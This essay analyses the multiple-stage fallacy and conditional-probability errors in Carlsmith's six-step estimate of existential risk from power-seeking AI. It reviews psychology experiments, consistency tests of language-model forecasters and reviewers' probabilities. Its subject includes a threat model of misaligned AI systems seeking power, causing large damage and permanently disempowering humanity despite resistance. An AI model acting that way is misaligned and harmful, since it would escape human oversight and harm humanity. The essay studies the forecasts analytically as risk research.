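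Besides the failure to condition, Yudkowsky complains that people overlook alternative routes to the outcome, so some of the listed stages are not necessary. The product then correctly gives only the probability of reaching the outcome by the listed route, which is why Carlsmith treated his 5% as a lower bound. Yudkowsky did not think this mattered much in Silver's case, though Arbital points out that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight in the sixth.

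Yudkowsky also complained that people prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of steps pushes any total towards zero, and that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to make the list longer. To agree with the markets in March, a forecaster had to say something like 90% for the delegates and 80% for the convention, which he thought would have sounded overconfident to anyone who didn't know the market price. Even someone who understands conditioning perfectly can't give a six-step argument more than 26% if they never go above 80% for a step.

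*Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue between two invented characters about AI risk, has an example in which the two problems are hard to separate. One character splits a claim whose correct probability is 90% into 24 parts that must all be true. Someone who gives each part 95% and treats them as independent gets about 29%. Getting 90% with equal probabilities would require about 99.6% for each part, which sounds absurdly confident. But if the parts depend on one another, the conditional probabilities needn't be equal. The first might be 95% and the later ones almost 100%, because if the first few parts are true, the rest usually are too.

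In a comment on that dialogue, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken idea that the chain rule is false. He agreed that people treat optional stages as necessary and condition badly on earlier ones, but thought too many readers had picked up the name "multiple stage fallacy" without reading the explanation. He advised imagining being in the world where the earlier steps have come true, and asking what one would have learned there, before judging the probability of the next step.

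What a forecaster would learn from a step coming true can depend on details that the step leaves out. Byrnes gave the example of a team of AI developers who notice problem A and fix it, then do the same with B and C. He thought this should make us expect the team to fix problem D after it appears, and make us less confident that they would prevent it. A team that had prevented all its earlier problems would deserve more confidence that it would prevent D. A step worded as "The team dealt with problems A, B and C" would be true of both teams, so a forecaster could not tell from it whether to become more or less confident that the team would prevent D.

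In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (2016) replied to Yudkowsky, who had used one of Kaufman's estimates as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. The estimate was of the chance that cryonics would succeed, meaning that someone would freeze his body at death and others would later revive him. Kaufman pointed out that, as a footnote explained, each probability assumed that none of the earlier failures had happened. For example, he had thought it fairly unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have cheap and powerful computers.

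Even so, Kaufman accepted that it is very hard to revise far enough, which he saw as "a real downside" of the method and a reason to trust its predictions less. A commenter on *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gave an example of what roughly 30 separate judgments can miss. Kaufman's numbers gave about a 3% chance that his body would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, one simple explanation would be that cryonics had become big and successful, and then almost every later risk would be smaller too. Kaufman could have allowed for cheap computers at one step and still missed this possibility, because it only becomes plausible after several surprises.

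Kaufman also argued that two failures were too few to judge the method by, and offered conversion funnels as a success. A web shop estimates the share of visitors who look at a product, the share of those who put it in the basket and the share of those who pay, then multiplies the three. He reported that such estimates do fairly well, and much better than a guess at the total. But the shop can get its conditional rates by counting the people who reach each step, so nobody has to imagine that an earlier step came true. The example therefore supports multiplying conditional probabilities, but it is little evidence of how well people estimate them for events that haven't happened.

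Carlsmith replied that estimating the whole conclusion with a single figure has its own bias, because it can hide how many things have to happen. He added that a flaw in one method doesn't show that another is better, and that some outcomes really do need many things to be true. He tried to check his estimate with the three-step version of his argument, which also came to about 5%. That is weak confirmation, because he had tried to make his numbers consistent across the versions. He doubted that the exercise removed much bias, since he was already used to thinking in six steps.

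In reply to readers, he predicted that most critics would disagree with his numbers for the steps, and that few would object only to multiplying them. If he was right, the multiple-stage fallacy explains less of the gap between him and his critics than the argument over the name suggests. The two kinds of disagreement are hard to tell apart, though, because a critic who conditions more thoroughly on the earlier steps will also give higher numbers for the later ones.

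### Deferring to whoever predicted the earlier steps

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, argues that forecasters will still give later steps too low a probability after allowing for every common cause they can think of. People usually break AI risk into steps because somebody disagrees with them about it. If the steps they doubted come true, that is evidence for whoever gave those steps higher probabilities. They should therefore move towards that person's estimate for the next step too, even if they can't follow the reasoning behind it. The post compares them to a trader who bets against the market and loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader will hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even though the reasons for each trade were unrelated and the trader has found no better theory of share prices.

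The principle is sound. It is the same calculation as in the two-view example, with people in place of views, so it is part of the conditional probability. A forecaster who has already taken other people's opinions into account shouldn't raise that probability again.

The size of the revision depends on how far apart the predictions were. Suppose a forecaster puts each step at 40%, a colleague puts each at 60%, and she gives the two judgments equal weight. If three steps come true, the weight on the colleague rises from 50% to 77%, but her probability for the fourth step rises only from 50% to 55%. To get anything like the 43-fold error in the first example, she would need to have thought the earlier steps nearly impossible while someone she took at least slightly seriously thought them likely.

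She would also have to decide how seriously to take that person before supposing the steps. For almost any three steps we suppose came true, we can find somebody who expected them, including people who expect every disaster. Carlsmith, answering a reader on a related point, imagined a man called Bob who had been wrong in 99 of 100 predictions. If Bob expected the three steps, supposing them should raise our trust in him, but from a very low level. A person can also list a step without predicting it. Carlsmith listed all six and thought it about 95% likely that at least one would fail.

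The post supports its argument with logical induction, a formal theory of how an ideal reasoner with limited computing time could assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Suppose a simple procedure produces a series of such statements. According to the post, if the reasoner assumes that all the statements so far are true, the probability it gives the next one will approach certainty as the list grows. This holds even if the reasoner thought each statement unlikely on its own and doesn't know why the procedure is right.

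This result is a good illustration of trust in a source whose reasons one can't inspect, but it concerns the limit of an endless list. It doesn't establish how quickly that limit is approached, so it doesn't show how much to raise the probability of the fourth of six steps. The steps in an argument about AI also don't come from a fixed procedure. A writer chooses them, often because people disagree about them. The post gives no track record for the broader claim that multiplying conditional probabilities gives systematically low answers, and reports having seen no good evidence of one. It states 75% confidence in its own claims.

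### Supposing more than the condition states

A forecaster who tries hard to imagine the earlier steps coming true can also revise too far. In the first example, someone might treat hard alignment as proof that the rival view is right and put disempowerment at 50%, not far above the correct 43%. But if hard alignment had a 5% chance under the ordinary view, the correct figure would be 6%, and 50% would be more than eight times that.

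People can also imagine a worse event than the condition requires, such as an open war between humans and machines. Carlsmith's step four requires more than $1 trillion of damage. He cites estimates of about $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster and about $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States alone, so an event could meet the condition by doing somewhat more damage than Chernobyl and far less than Covid-19. The condition also adds up the damage from all the systems involved, so many separate failures over several years could together meet it.

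In an invented example, three quarters of the worlds in which step four is true contain a costly but limited failure, after which disempowerment has a 25% chance. The other quarter contain something close to open conflict, after which the chance is 85%. The average is Carlsmith's 40%. A person who imagines only the second kind of world would estimate 85%, which raises the final figure from 5.1% to about 11%. The 85% would be right if the chain had an extra step, with a probability of 25%, for the failure being that severe. Without that step, the person is assuming that every failure comes close to open conflict.

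Gregory Lewis, in the discussion of Carlsmith's draft, thought that forecasters of world politics tend to overreact to a suggestive first event. After a clash between two countries, for example, they raise their estimate of the chance of war too far. Asking how likely each further step is, given the ones before, usually lowers their estimate. He described this as a common tool among better forecasters, though his own longest chain had four steps and Carlsmith's has six. He added that a list of alternative routes to an outcome can also mislead, if each route seems not too improbable and the reader concludes that the outcome must be very likely.

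Carlsmith put step five at 40%. He thought things would be "looking dire" once misaligned systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, a worse outlook than he would have had beforehand. But he also thought the world might still get its act together at that point, and that slower growth in AI abilities would leave more room for it to do so.

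## What people answer when asked for a conditional probability

In his 1929 manuscript *General Propositions and Causality*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey described how two people argue about "If p, will q?" when neither knows whether p is true. In a footnote reproduced in *Ramsey's Lost Counterfactual*, he wrote that they add p "hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and argue about q on that basis. If p turns out false, their degrees of belief in q given p become void, like bets on a cancelled race.

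Anyone who supplies the numbers for a step-by-step estimate has to do the same with the earlier steps. Psychologists have since tested whether people do this when asked for a number.

### "If" and "and"

Evans, Handley and Over (2003), in *Conditionals and conditional probability*, told people how often four kinds of case occurred (p and q, p without q, q without p, and neither) and asked how likely the statement "if p then q" was. They compared three possible answers. Take the statement "if it rains, the bus runs late" and the commuter's 100 mornings. In elementary logic the statement is false only on the 15 rainy mornings when the bus is on time, so it is 85% likely. The conditional probability is 50%, and the probability of rain and a late bus together is 15%.

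Evidence from three experiments ruled out the first answer. Half of the participants used the conditional probability, and most of the others used the probability of "p and q". Over and Evans (2003), in *The probability of conditionals*, argue that both groups are attempting a version of Ramsey's procedure. The procedure could go wrong if, for example, someone supposes rain, thinks of the rainy mornings when the bus was late, and then compares them with all 100 mornings instead of the 30 rainy ones.

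In an argument with several steps, the probability of "p and q" is the cumulative probability, and multiplying cumulative probabilities gives a total that is far too low. If the same split appeared among people who agreed with all of Carlsmith's numbers, half would answer 95% for step six and half would answer about 5%. Averaging everyone's answers at each step and multiplying the averages would give a total of about 0.6%, although everyone believed the total was about 5% and half had answered correctly.

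The finding may not fully apply to AI risk, because Evans and colleagues asked for the probability of a whole "if" statement, while questions about AI risk more often ask how likely one claim is, assuming another. *The probability of causal conditionals*, by Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues, reports three further experiments using statements about causes, which are closer to the steps of an AI argument. The results also supported the view that people judge "if p then q" by the probability of q given p.

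### Shapes and future events

Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, asked for conditional probabilities more directly. They showed 45 Princeton students 12 sets of 20 coloured shapes, flashing each set on a screen four times, for one second each time, so that nobody could count the shapes. After each showing the students answered one question, such as how likely a randomly chosen shape was to be red, to be a red square, or to be square "assuming that it is red".

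| True conditional probability | Students' conditional answer | True joint probability | Students' joint answer | Joint answer divided by marginal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 35% | 10% | 19% | 70% |
| 67% | 63% | 40% | 50% | 93% |
| 89% | 82% | 80% | 80% | 103% |

The conditional answers were close to the truth. If half of the students had given their joint answer instead, the average in the first row would have been about 26%, not 35%. So the word "assuming" and a short condition seem to be enough for most people to answer the right question about things they have just seen. The students did worse on the joint probabilities, which they overestimated in the first two rows. They also tended to underestimate the marginal probabilities, so a conditional probability calculated from their joint and marginal answers was much too high.

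Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to a question about AI. They recruited 557 people online and used 12 pairs of future events, such as humans walking on Mars by 2050 and NASA merging with the European Space Agency by 2030. Each participant answered only one question about any pair. On average, people gave 46% to the event used as the condition, 43% to both events happening, 45% to the other event assuming the condition, and 42% to the condition happening without the other event. The 43% and the 42% should add up to 46%, because the condition must happen either with the other event or without it, but they add up to 85%.

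People therefore gave almost the same number for "A and B" as for "A, assuming B". Someone who reads a conditional question as a cumulative one might answer well above the 5.4% that Carlsmith's numbers imply for step five, and the error in the total would then be smaller than the earlier calculations suggest. An older study, Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), had people choose between a gamble on one simple event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices also suggested that they put the probability of the series too close to that of its parts. A person who thinks of Carlsmith's conclusion as six events with chances between 40% and 95% may likewise overestimate the chance of all six when asked in one question. Bar-Hillel's result is about compound events, so it gives no particular prediction for someone who supposes the first five steps and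 judges only the sixth.

The experiment on future events can't show whether people answer with the marginal probability. Zhao and colleagues never asked how likely a Mars landing was without assuming anything else, so a participant who ignored the merger would look the same in their data as one who assumed it would happen and thought it made no difference to the landing.

There is also reason to expect unprecedented events to be harder than shapes. With shapes, a person can look only at the objects on the screen that meet the condition. *Partition-edit-count* describes how people extend this method to other problems by dividing the possibilities into cases that seem equally likely, striking out those the condition excludes and counting the rest. That works for cards and dice. But if the only cases a person can think of for step five are that it happens or it doesn't, the method gives 50%.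 Using 50% at every step gives 1.6%, the same total as Silver's six stages.

*Naive probability* (2015) presents a model of how people judge one-off events, in which they treat the supposed event as evidence that may or may not be relevant to the other one. Under this model, a person who sees no connection between weak coordination in step four and the spread of the damage in step five would not change their probability for step five, and so would give the marginal answer. All of these studies used short conditions, such as "assuming that it is red". Someone judging step six has to keep five claims in mind, work out what they imply together and then judge a sixth, and success with short conditions is weak evidence that people can do this.

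### Random error

Costello and Watts (2016), in *A model of conditional probability judgment*, think that people follow probability theory but make random errors. These errors should cancel out in some combinations of a person's answers and distort others, and the results of the paper's experiment fitted this pattern.

A simple version of the idea shows how random error could affect a six-step question. Suppose a person judges probabilities by imagining many possible worlds and counting, and misreads one time in ten whether a claim is true in a given world. They agree with all of Carlsmith's numbers, and we ask them about step six. The first five steps are all true in 5.4 worlds out of 100. The person recognises 4.9 of these, but also wrongly includes about 9.5 of the other 94.6. In two thirds of the worlds they are considering, then, the condition is false, and step six is almost never true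 there. With step six misread at the same rate, their answer is about 36% instead of 95%.

If we repeat the calculation for the other steps, using the earlier assumptions about accidents and curiosity, the multiplied estimate falls from 5.1% to about 0.9%. The same person, asked directly for the probability that all six steps come true, would say 14%, because misreading a tenth of the many worlds without a catastrophe adds far more than misreading a tenth of the few worlds with one takes away. One estimate is much too low and the other much too high, even though the person understood the question and remembered the condition. A gap between someone's multiplied and direct estimates therefore doesn't prove that they failed to condition.

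The one-in-ten error rate is invented, and the result depends on it. With an error rate of one in fifty, the answer for step six is 69%. The theory is also disputed. Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy probability judgment, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality*, accept several points from an earlier paper by Costello and Watts, but argue that newer experiments contradict Costello and Watts's explanation of the conjunction fallacy. If Crupi and Tentori are right, people who rate "A and B" above B alone are not just making random mistakes.

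### Wording that invites a slip

Zhao and colleagues also asked every question about shapes in a second form, such as "What percent of the blue shapes in the set are circles?" Answers to the two forms differed by only about two percentage points on average. In the experiments behind *Partition-edit-count*, however, irrelevant information and small changes in wording altered people's answers to conditional problems. Neither team tested questionnaires about AI, so the effect of particular phrases there is a matter of judgment.

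A questionnaire may state the condition only once, at the top, with an instruction such as "for each question, assume that the earlier statements are true". This is correct, but the assumption changes with each question. The reader has to assume one claim at step two and five claims at step six, where the page may show only the sixth. Someone who takes a break halfway through, or goes back to change one answer, can easily judge a claim without assuming the earlier ones.

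Repeating "by 2070" in each question makes this more likely, because the date lets each question make sense without the earlier steps. "By 2070, AI systems will permanently disempower humanity" looks like an ordinary forecasting tournament question, where the right answer is the chance that this happens by that date. The date still matters to a conditional answer, because if APS systems first become feasible in 2065, only five years remain for the later steps.

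Later steps often sound like separate forecasts even without a date. "AI systems will seek power" is a complete claim about the actual future, and people have opinions about it before they see the questionnaire. Wording a question with "would", as in "how likely would these systems be to seek power?", at least prompts the reader to look for the condition. Phrases that refer to an earlier step, like "this disempowerment" in Carlsmith's step six, remind the reader of the chain but could also encourage the cumulative reading, in which the question is whether all the steps happen.

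Stating the full condition at the start of every question avoids most of these problems. For example, one question written for AI systems in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) first supposes that the Democrats win the US House of Representatives in the 2026 midterms, then asks whether the space industry's annual revenues will pass $1 trillion. A question in this form for step six of Carlsmith's argument would have to begin with five such clauses, including the definition of an APS system.

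### Language models as forecasters

Zhao and colleagues divided their questions about future events among many people because anyone who saw all the questions about one pair of events could have made the answers consistent. Researchers can ask a language model each question in a separate session, with no memory of the others, and then check whether its marginal, conditional and joint probabilities obey the chain rule. These answers need not be consistent, and *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) calls inconsistency "the rule rather than the exception".

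Paleka and colleagues checked whether a model's P(A) times its P(B | A) matched its answer for "A and B", and did the same for chains of three events. They took events from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, from news articles and from invented questions about developments up to 2028. The table gives the share of question sets on which two OpenAI models broke this rule.

| Questions | Model | Two-step chain | Three-step chain |
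|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus and Manifold | o1-mini | 41% | 30% |
| News articles | o1-mini | 66% | 54% |
| Events up to 2028 | GPT-4o | 66% | 65% |

Paleka and colleagues calculated the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model's probabilities. They set the threshold for a violation at the profit available when a forecaster gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. This threshold is fairly lenient. By their formula, a model that gives 50% to A and 50% to B given A, which implies 25% for both, passes if it gives both anything from about 17% to 34%. If the first two probabilities multiply to 5%, it passes with anything from about 2% to 10%.

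The lower figures for three-step chains don't show that longer chains are easier. A second measure is based on the sampling error of a forecaster who simulates the future many times. By that measure, o1-mini broke the three-step rule on 71% of the news questions and the two-step rule on 70%, while GPT-4o broke them on 89% and 71% of the 2028 questions. Neither measure identifies which answer is wrong. A model could fail by ignoring the condition and giving a marginal probability, or by conditioning correctly but overestimating the chance of both events, as the people in Zhao's experiment did.

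Both of those models date from 2024, and newer ones can do much better. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven current models on the law of total probability, which also ties marginal answers to conditional ones. A typical item described the track records of some news sources and what they had reported about a claim. In separate sessions, Potash asked how likely the claim was, how likely one source was to be careful, and how likely the claim was if that source was careful or careless. The first answer should equal the average of the two conditional answers, weighted by the probability that the source was careful or careless. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the average mismatch was only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points.

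The smaller models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, had their largest mismatches when the evidence was in words and the claim required several linked claims to all be true. Near a probability of 50%, the mismatches were roughly 15 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 19 for Claude Haiku 5.5. An argument about AI risk has both features. But each of Potash's items had a known correct answer that depended only on the records supplied, so even the best models' results don't establish how consistent those models would be about AI in 2070.

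Potash also compared the models' direct answers, and the figures calculated from their conditional answers, with the known correct answers. On the items where Gemini's answers disagreed most, the calculated figure was usually closer to the truth. For Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found that context had a large effect on how consistent models' answers were. They asked 15 models about future stock returns, with no conditional questions, and calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked by exploiting inconsistent answers. This profit ranged from about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, their main test model, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B's answers were less consistent when the questions covered two stocks together as well as each stock alone. Irrelevant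 details in the prompt could raise the guaranteed profit about tenfold, and instructions to follow a particular forecasting procedure also raised it considerably.

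## What the reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave

Open Philanthropy sent Carlsmith's draft to outside reviewers. Carlsmith (2021) published twelve of their replies and a table of their numbers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Ten reviewers gave their names, including several philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. The two anonymous reviewers were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. Carlsmith also mentions a review by an academic economist who declined to make it public.

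The questionnaire stated its conditions carefully. Aschenbrenner's completed copy, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), shows that every question after the first listed all the earlier steps. The question for step four began "By 2070, and conditional on TIMELINES, INCENTIVES, and ALIGNMENT DIFFICULTY above". The capitals are labels, so a reviewer had to remember or look up the claims behind them. A footnote explained probability by comparing two bets, one of them on Kanye West becoming the next president. That example involves an unconditional probability, and the form did not similarly explain conditional ones.

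After the six questions, the form listed Carlsmith's own numbers and their product, about 5%. The next question was about the reviewer's overall probability of catastrophe "from scenarios where all of 1-6 are true". The table shows the answers, with each product recalculated.

| Reviewer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Multiplied estimate | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
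| Nate Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for steps 4–6 together | – | – | 77% | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
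| Anonymous 1 (engineer) | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 1.7% (five steps) | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.52% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.41% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 (computer scientist) | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.0005% | below 0.001% |
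| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.000022% | 0.00002% |

Nine reviewers gave a number for every step. For eight of them, the stated total matches the product of those numbers, though Levinstein's matches least closely. This doesn't show that they conditioned correctly, because most of them probably got the total by multiplying, and multiplying marginal probabilities would have produced the same match. Garfinkel, in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, wrote "My answers imply a probability of .4%", and Lifland wrote out the whole multiplication.

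### Numbers that cannot be marginal

Step four is nested in step one and step five in step four, so the marginal probabilities of these three steps can only stay level or fall. If the numbers in a row rise from one of these steps to the next, they can't all be marginal probabilities.

Aschenbrenner gave 25% for step one and 65% for step four, so his 65% can't be marginal. Garfinkel, Kokotajlo, Levinstein, Lifland and Wallace also gave step four a higher number than step one. Nanda, Tarsney and the anonymous engineer gave step five a higher number than step four, though Nanda's was only one percentage point higher. All nine must have given a conditional probability for at least one of these steps.

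This test doesn't work for step six. The question there is whether "this disempowerment" would be an existential catastrophe, so a person could answer 95% after imagining only the disempowerment. The test also can't detect a reviewer who supposed step one but forgot the others, or one who supposed all the earlier steps but revised their estimate too little.

The engineer does seem to have revised the estimate for step five on the assumption that step four had happened. According to Carlsmith's summary, this reviewer hoped that warning shots (small failures that alert people to the danger) would prevent high-impact failures, and gave step four only 10%. If a high-impact failure happens anyway, warning shots have not prevented it, and the engineer gave step five 90%.

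Wallace and the engineer also described how an early step could make a later one less likely. Both thought that building very capable systems might require knowing how to control their goals. If so, supposing that APS systems are feasible should lower the probability of step three. Wallace gave feasibility only a 10% chance, so this supposition changes a lot for him.

### Kokotajlo's 65%

Of the reviewers who gave all six probabilities and an overall estimate, only Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave an estimate that differs from the product of the six. His probabilities multiply to 43.5%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

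Part of the gap could come from catastrophes that skip a step. The total in Carlsmith's table is labeled as the chance of doom by 2070, and it was not necessarily calculated from the steps. For comparison, Lifland put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35–40%, which is 5 to 10 percentage points above the product of his step probabilities.

Kokotajlo would need 21.5 extra percentage points, which are hard to find. His numbers imply a 25% chance that APS systems are feasible but step two or step three fails, and the main skipped-step catastrophes Carlsmith thought of would happen in such worlds. To fill the whole gap, about 86% of these worlds would have to end in catastrophe. Kokotajlo's numbers imply 84% when both steps hold, so worlds where one of them fails would have to be about as dangerous.

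He more likely thought that his own step numbers were too low. Carlsmith's summary of his objections includes worries about the multi-stage fallacy and an argument for deferring at least a little to pessimists, and both are reasons to put the total above the product. If step one stays at 77%, the other five steps must average about 97% to give a total of 65%. Raising only step three, his lowest number, to 100% would give a total of just 58%.

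If this is what he did, his row contains two estimates of the same thing, and he trusted the direct one more. The estimates differ by a factor of about 1.5. We can't tell from this which was closer to the truth, or how much of the difference comes from conditioning.

### How reviewers read the conditions

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit, is the only reviewer known to have admitted this kind of mistake. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he gave 85%, 95% and 95% for the three-step version in Carlsmith's appendix. He added that these numbers seemed a bit too low, probably because he had "failed to account properly for the multi-stage fallacy", and also because a catastrophe might not quite fit all three steps.

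The slip can't have lowered his total much. If we keep his 85% for step one, perfect conditioning would raise the total from 77% to 85% at most. Step two of this version leaves out incentives, so his 95% would be only partly conditional in the six-step chain. The difference is again small, because 95% is so close to 100%. If strong incentives have a 90% chance, for example, an overall probability of 95% implies at least 94% given strong incentives.

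Soares's three probabilities are also for slightly different claims from Carlsmith's. He said he would use his own, broader concept of a dangerous AI system instead of trying to fit his thinking to the definition of an APS system. When Carlsmith asked how the odds would change if such systems arrived after 2070, Soares said they would be much better. His 95% for alignment being hard therefore depends partly on the assumption that the systems arrive soon.

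Aschenbrenner made what he called "a conditional probability point" about step six. He thought that people would fight a badly misaligned AI and probably win, so AI systems that had taken over were more likely to be the subtly misaligned kind that nobody had bothered to stop. If, for example, four in five misaligned systems are subtly misaligned and take over 30% of the time, while the rest take over 5% of the time, the subtle kind accounts for 96% of takeovers. A reviewer who supposes a takeover but still assumes that four in five of the systems are subtly misaligned would make the outcome look worse than these beliefs imply.

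Carlsmith agreed that one should condition on the takeover but disagreed about what that would show. He replied that in most worlds where steps one to five hold, people would have wanted to stop the process and failed. A takeover against strong resistance is evidence that the systems were very capable, but it is little evidence that their goals were good. So two people can suppose the same five steps and draw opposite conclusions, because the steps don't specify why people lost control.

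Aschenbrenner also changed the meaning of a step. At step five he counted mostly catastrophic disempowerment and gave 20%, then gave 50% for step six. He noted that his step six number would have been lower if he had included subtle disempowerment at step five. The product is unaffected as long as both numbers use the same meaning. If he had counted every kind of disempowerment, he might have given 40% and 25%, which also multiply to 10%. But if "catastrophic" at step five already meant an existential catastrophe, step six should have been close to 100%, and his total would be about 1% instead of 0.5%. His stated reason for the 50% was that an AI might turn out to have better values than people do. That is separate from the doubt about subtle misalignment, so he probably didn't count the same doubt twice.

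Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 65% for step four, as he had accepted the 80% and the 40% before it. But he said that the "vast majority" of his 40% for step three consisted of subtle misalignment, which was not how Carlsmith saw it. Carlsmith's 65% is conditional on Carlsmith's version of step three, so it applies to Aschenbrenner's milder version only if mild misalignment does a trillion dollars of damage just as often. Aschenbrenner may have thought it does, since he found damage on the scale of climate change quite plausible and remarked that terrorists could already do a lot of damage without powerful AI.

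Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, had trouble imagining the condition, a trillion dollars of damage. That could mean a financial crash, a leaked pathogen, ruined infrastructure or a policy that slowed growth, and he thought some of these would be much more worrying signs of what was coming than others. He would have preferred to skip step four and estimate disempowerment directly. Skipping it would lose nothing, because step five can't happen without step four. His 50% and 30% for the two steps would become 15% for disempowerment given the first three steps.

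He also noted at step three that he was assuming "some minimum level of seriousness", because some misalignment might be benign. His 15% is therefore for a narrower claim than the one in the question, and his later numbers fit it only if he kept the same minimum in mind. In these notes, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel were reinterpreting the steps as they went along, not forgetting a condition.

### Anonymous reviewer 2

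The computer scientist gave far below 0.1% for step six, and Carlsmith's table has the note "possible misinterpretation of premise?" beside the number. The nine other people who answered that question gave between 50% and 98%.

If the number is conditional, this reviewer thinks that if AI systems permanently disempowered almost all of humanity, the chance that this would be an existential catastrophe is less than 0.1%. Multiplying the reviewer's numbers then gives at most 50% × 1% × 0.1%, or 0.0005%. Including the missing number for step three could only make the estimate smaller.

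If the reviewer's "far below 0.1%" is cumulative, it is the probability that all six steps come true, and the conditional probability of step six could be anything. For example, a reviewer who gives 0.01% to the first five steps together and 0.0095% to all six agrees with Carlsmith's 95% for step six.

The stated total of less than 0.001% fits both readings because it is far below 0.1%. The cumulative reading makes the reviewer's views less unusual, but it is inferred from one strange number. The reviewer might also have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean the death of everyone, or have had a favorable view of a future run by machines.

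Replacing the doubtful number with Carlsmith's 95% makes the ceiling about a thousand times higher, just under 0.5%. The estimate would still be low, because the reviewer gave disempowerment a probability far below 1%. But that probability is ambiguous in the same way. If it was the chance that disempowerment ever happens, it already includes the reviewer's 50% doubt about incentives and any doubt about alignment, so the multiplication counts those doubts twice.

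### Thorstad's 0.1% and 0.5%

Thorstad, a philosopher, gave step three a probability of 0.1%. He gave disempowerment 0.5%, supposing that step three had come true and had led to a trillion dollars of damage. His total is 1 in 4.5 million. His is the only complete row in which the numbers fall from step one to step four and again to step five, as marginal probabilities would.

His 30% for step four can hardly be marginal, though. If it were, he would have expected power-seeking AI systems to do a trillion dollars of damage in 30% of all futures while thinking it almost certain that alignment would not be so hard. He seems to have given that number conditional on step three. The 0.5%, taken alone, could be marginal or conditional. If it were his marginal probability of disempowerment, his beliefs would imply a total of at least 0.49%, about 22,000 times the figure he stated and close to Garfinkel's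 and Aschenbrenner's totals. But nothing else in his row supports that reading, and the question stated the conditions in full.

If Thorstad did suppose all four steps, we can work out what would justify his 0.5% for disempowerment. Suppose that, given steps one and two, he divides his belief between his own view and Carlsmith's. On Carlsmith's view, steps three and four both come true 26% of the time, and disempowerment follows in 40% of those cases. Thorstad's own numbers put the chance of both steps at 0.03%. Since 0.5% is one eightieth of 40%, Carlsmith's view can account for at most one eightieth of that 0.03%. He must therefore give that view a weight of no more than about 1 in 70,000.

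If Carlsmith's view had a weight of 1 in 1,000, it would account for 87% of the worlds where steps three and four come true, so the answer for step five should be at least 35%. The total would be about 70 times higher, but still only 0.0015%. A reader who knows just the total would hardly notice the change, because the 0.1% at step three keeps the total tiny. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* suggested being more hesitant about very low numbers in a conjunction than about very high ones. The arithmetic supports this, since raising Thorstad's 0.1% to 1% would multiply his total by ten, while raising his 98% to 100% would increase it by only 2%.

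Thorstad can give a weight below 1 in 70,000, extreme as that sounds, without holding so low an opinion of Carlsmith in general. He needs only to doubt disempowerment for reasons that would still hold if he were wrong about alignment. For example, he might think that even badly misaligned systems couldn't gain permanent control over nearly everyone, because people would recover from the damage. Carlsmith's summary does list scepticism about permanent disempowerment separately from Thorstad's other objections.

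One of those objections is harder to keep once step three is assumed. Thorstad wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all tend to seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) later argued that the case for worry needs a strong version of this claim, which none of its leading defences establishes. If doubt about the claim was also the reason for his 0.1% in 2021, then that doubt is mistaken in many of the worlds where step three is true, and he can't use it again at step five. His two numbers are consistent if the second rests on the difficulty of taking control, but the second is far too low if it rests on doubt that AI systems would want control.

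### Lifland's complaint about the framing

Lifland, a forecaster, thought the steps would bias people towards low numbers even if they conditioned correctly, because the steps lead people to ask how likely a particular AI system, or set of systems, is to disempower humanity. He thought it better to ask how likely the world is to reach a state where nobody will deploy such a system.

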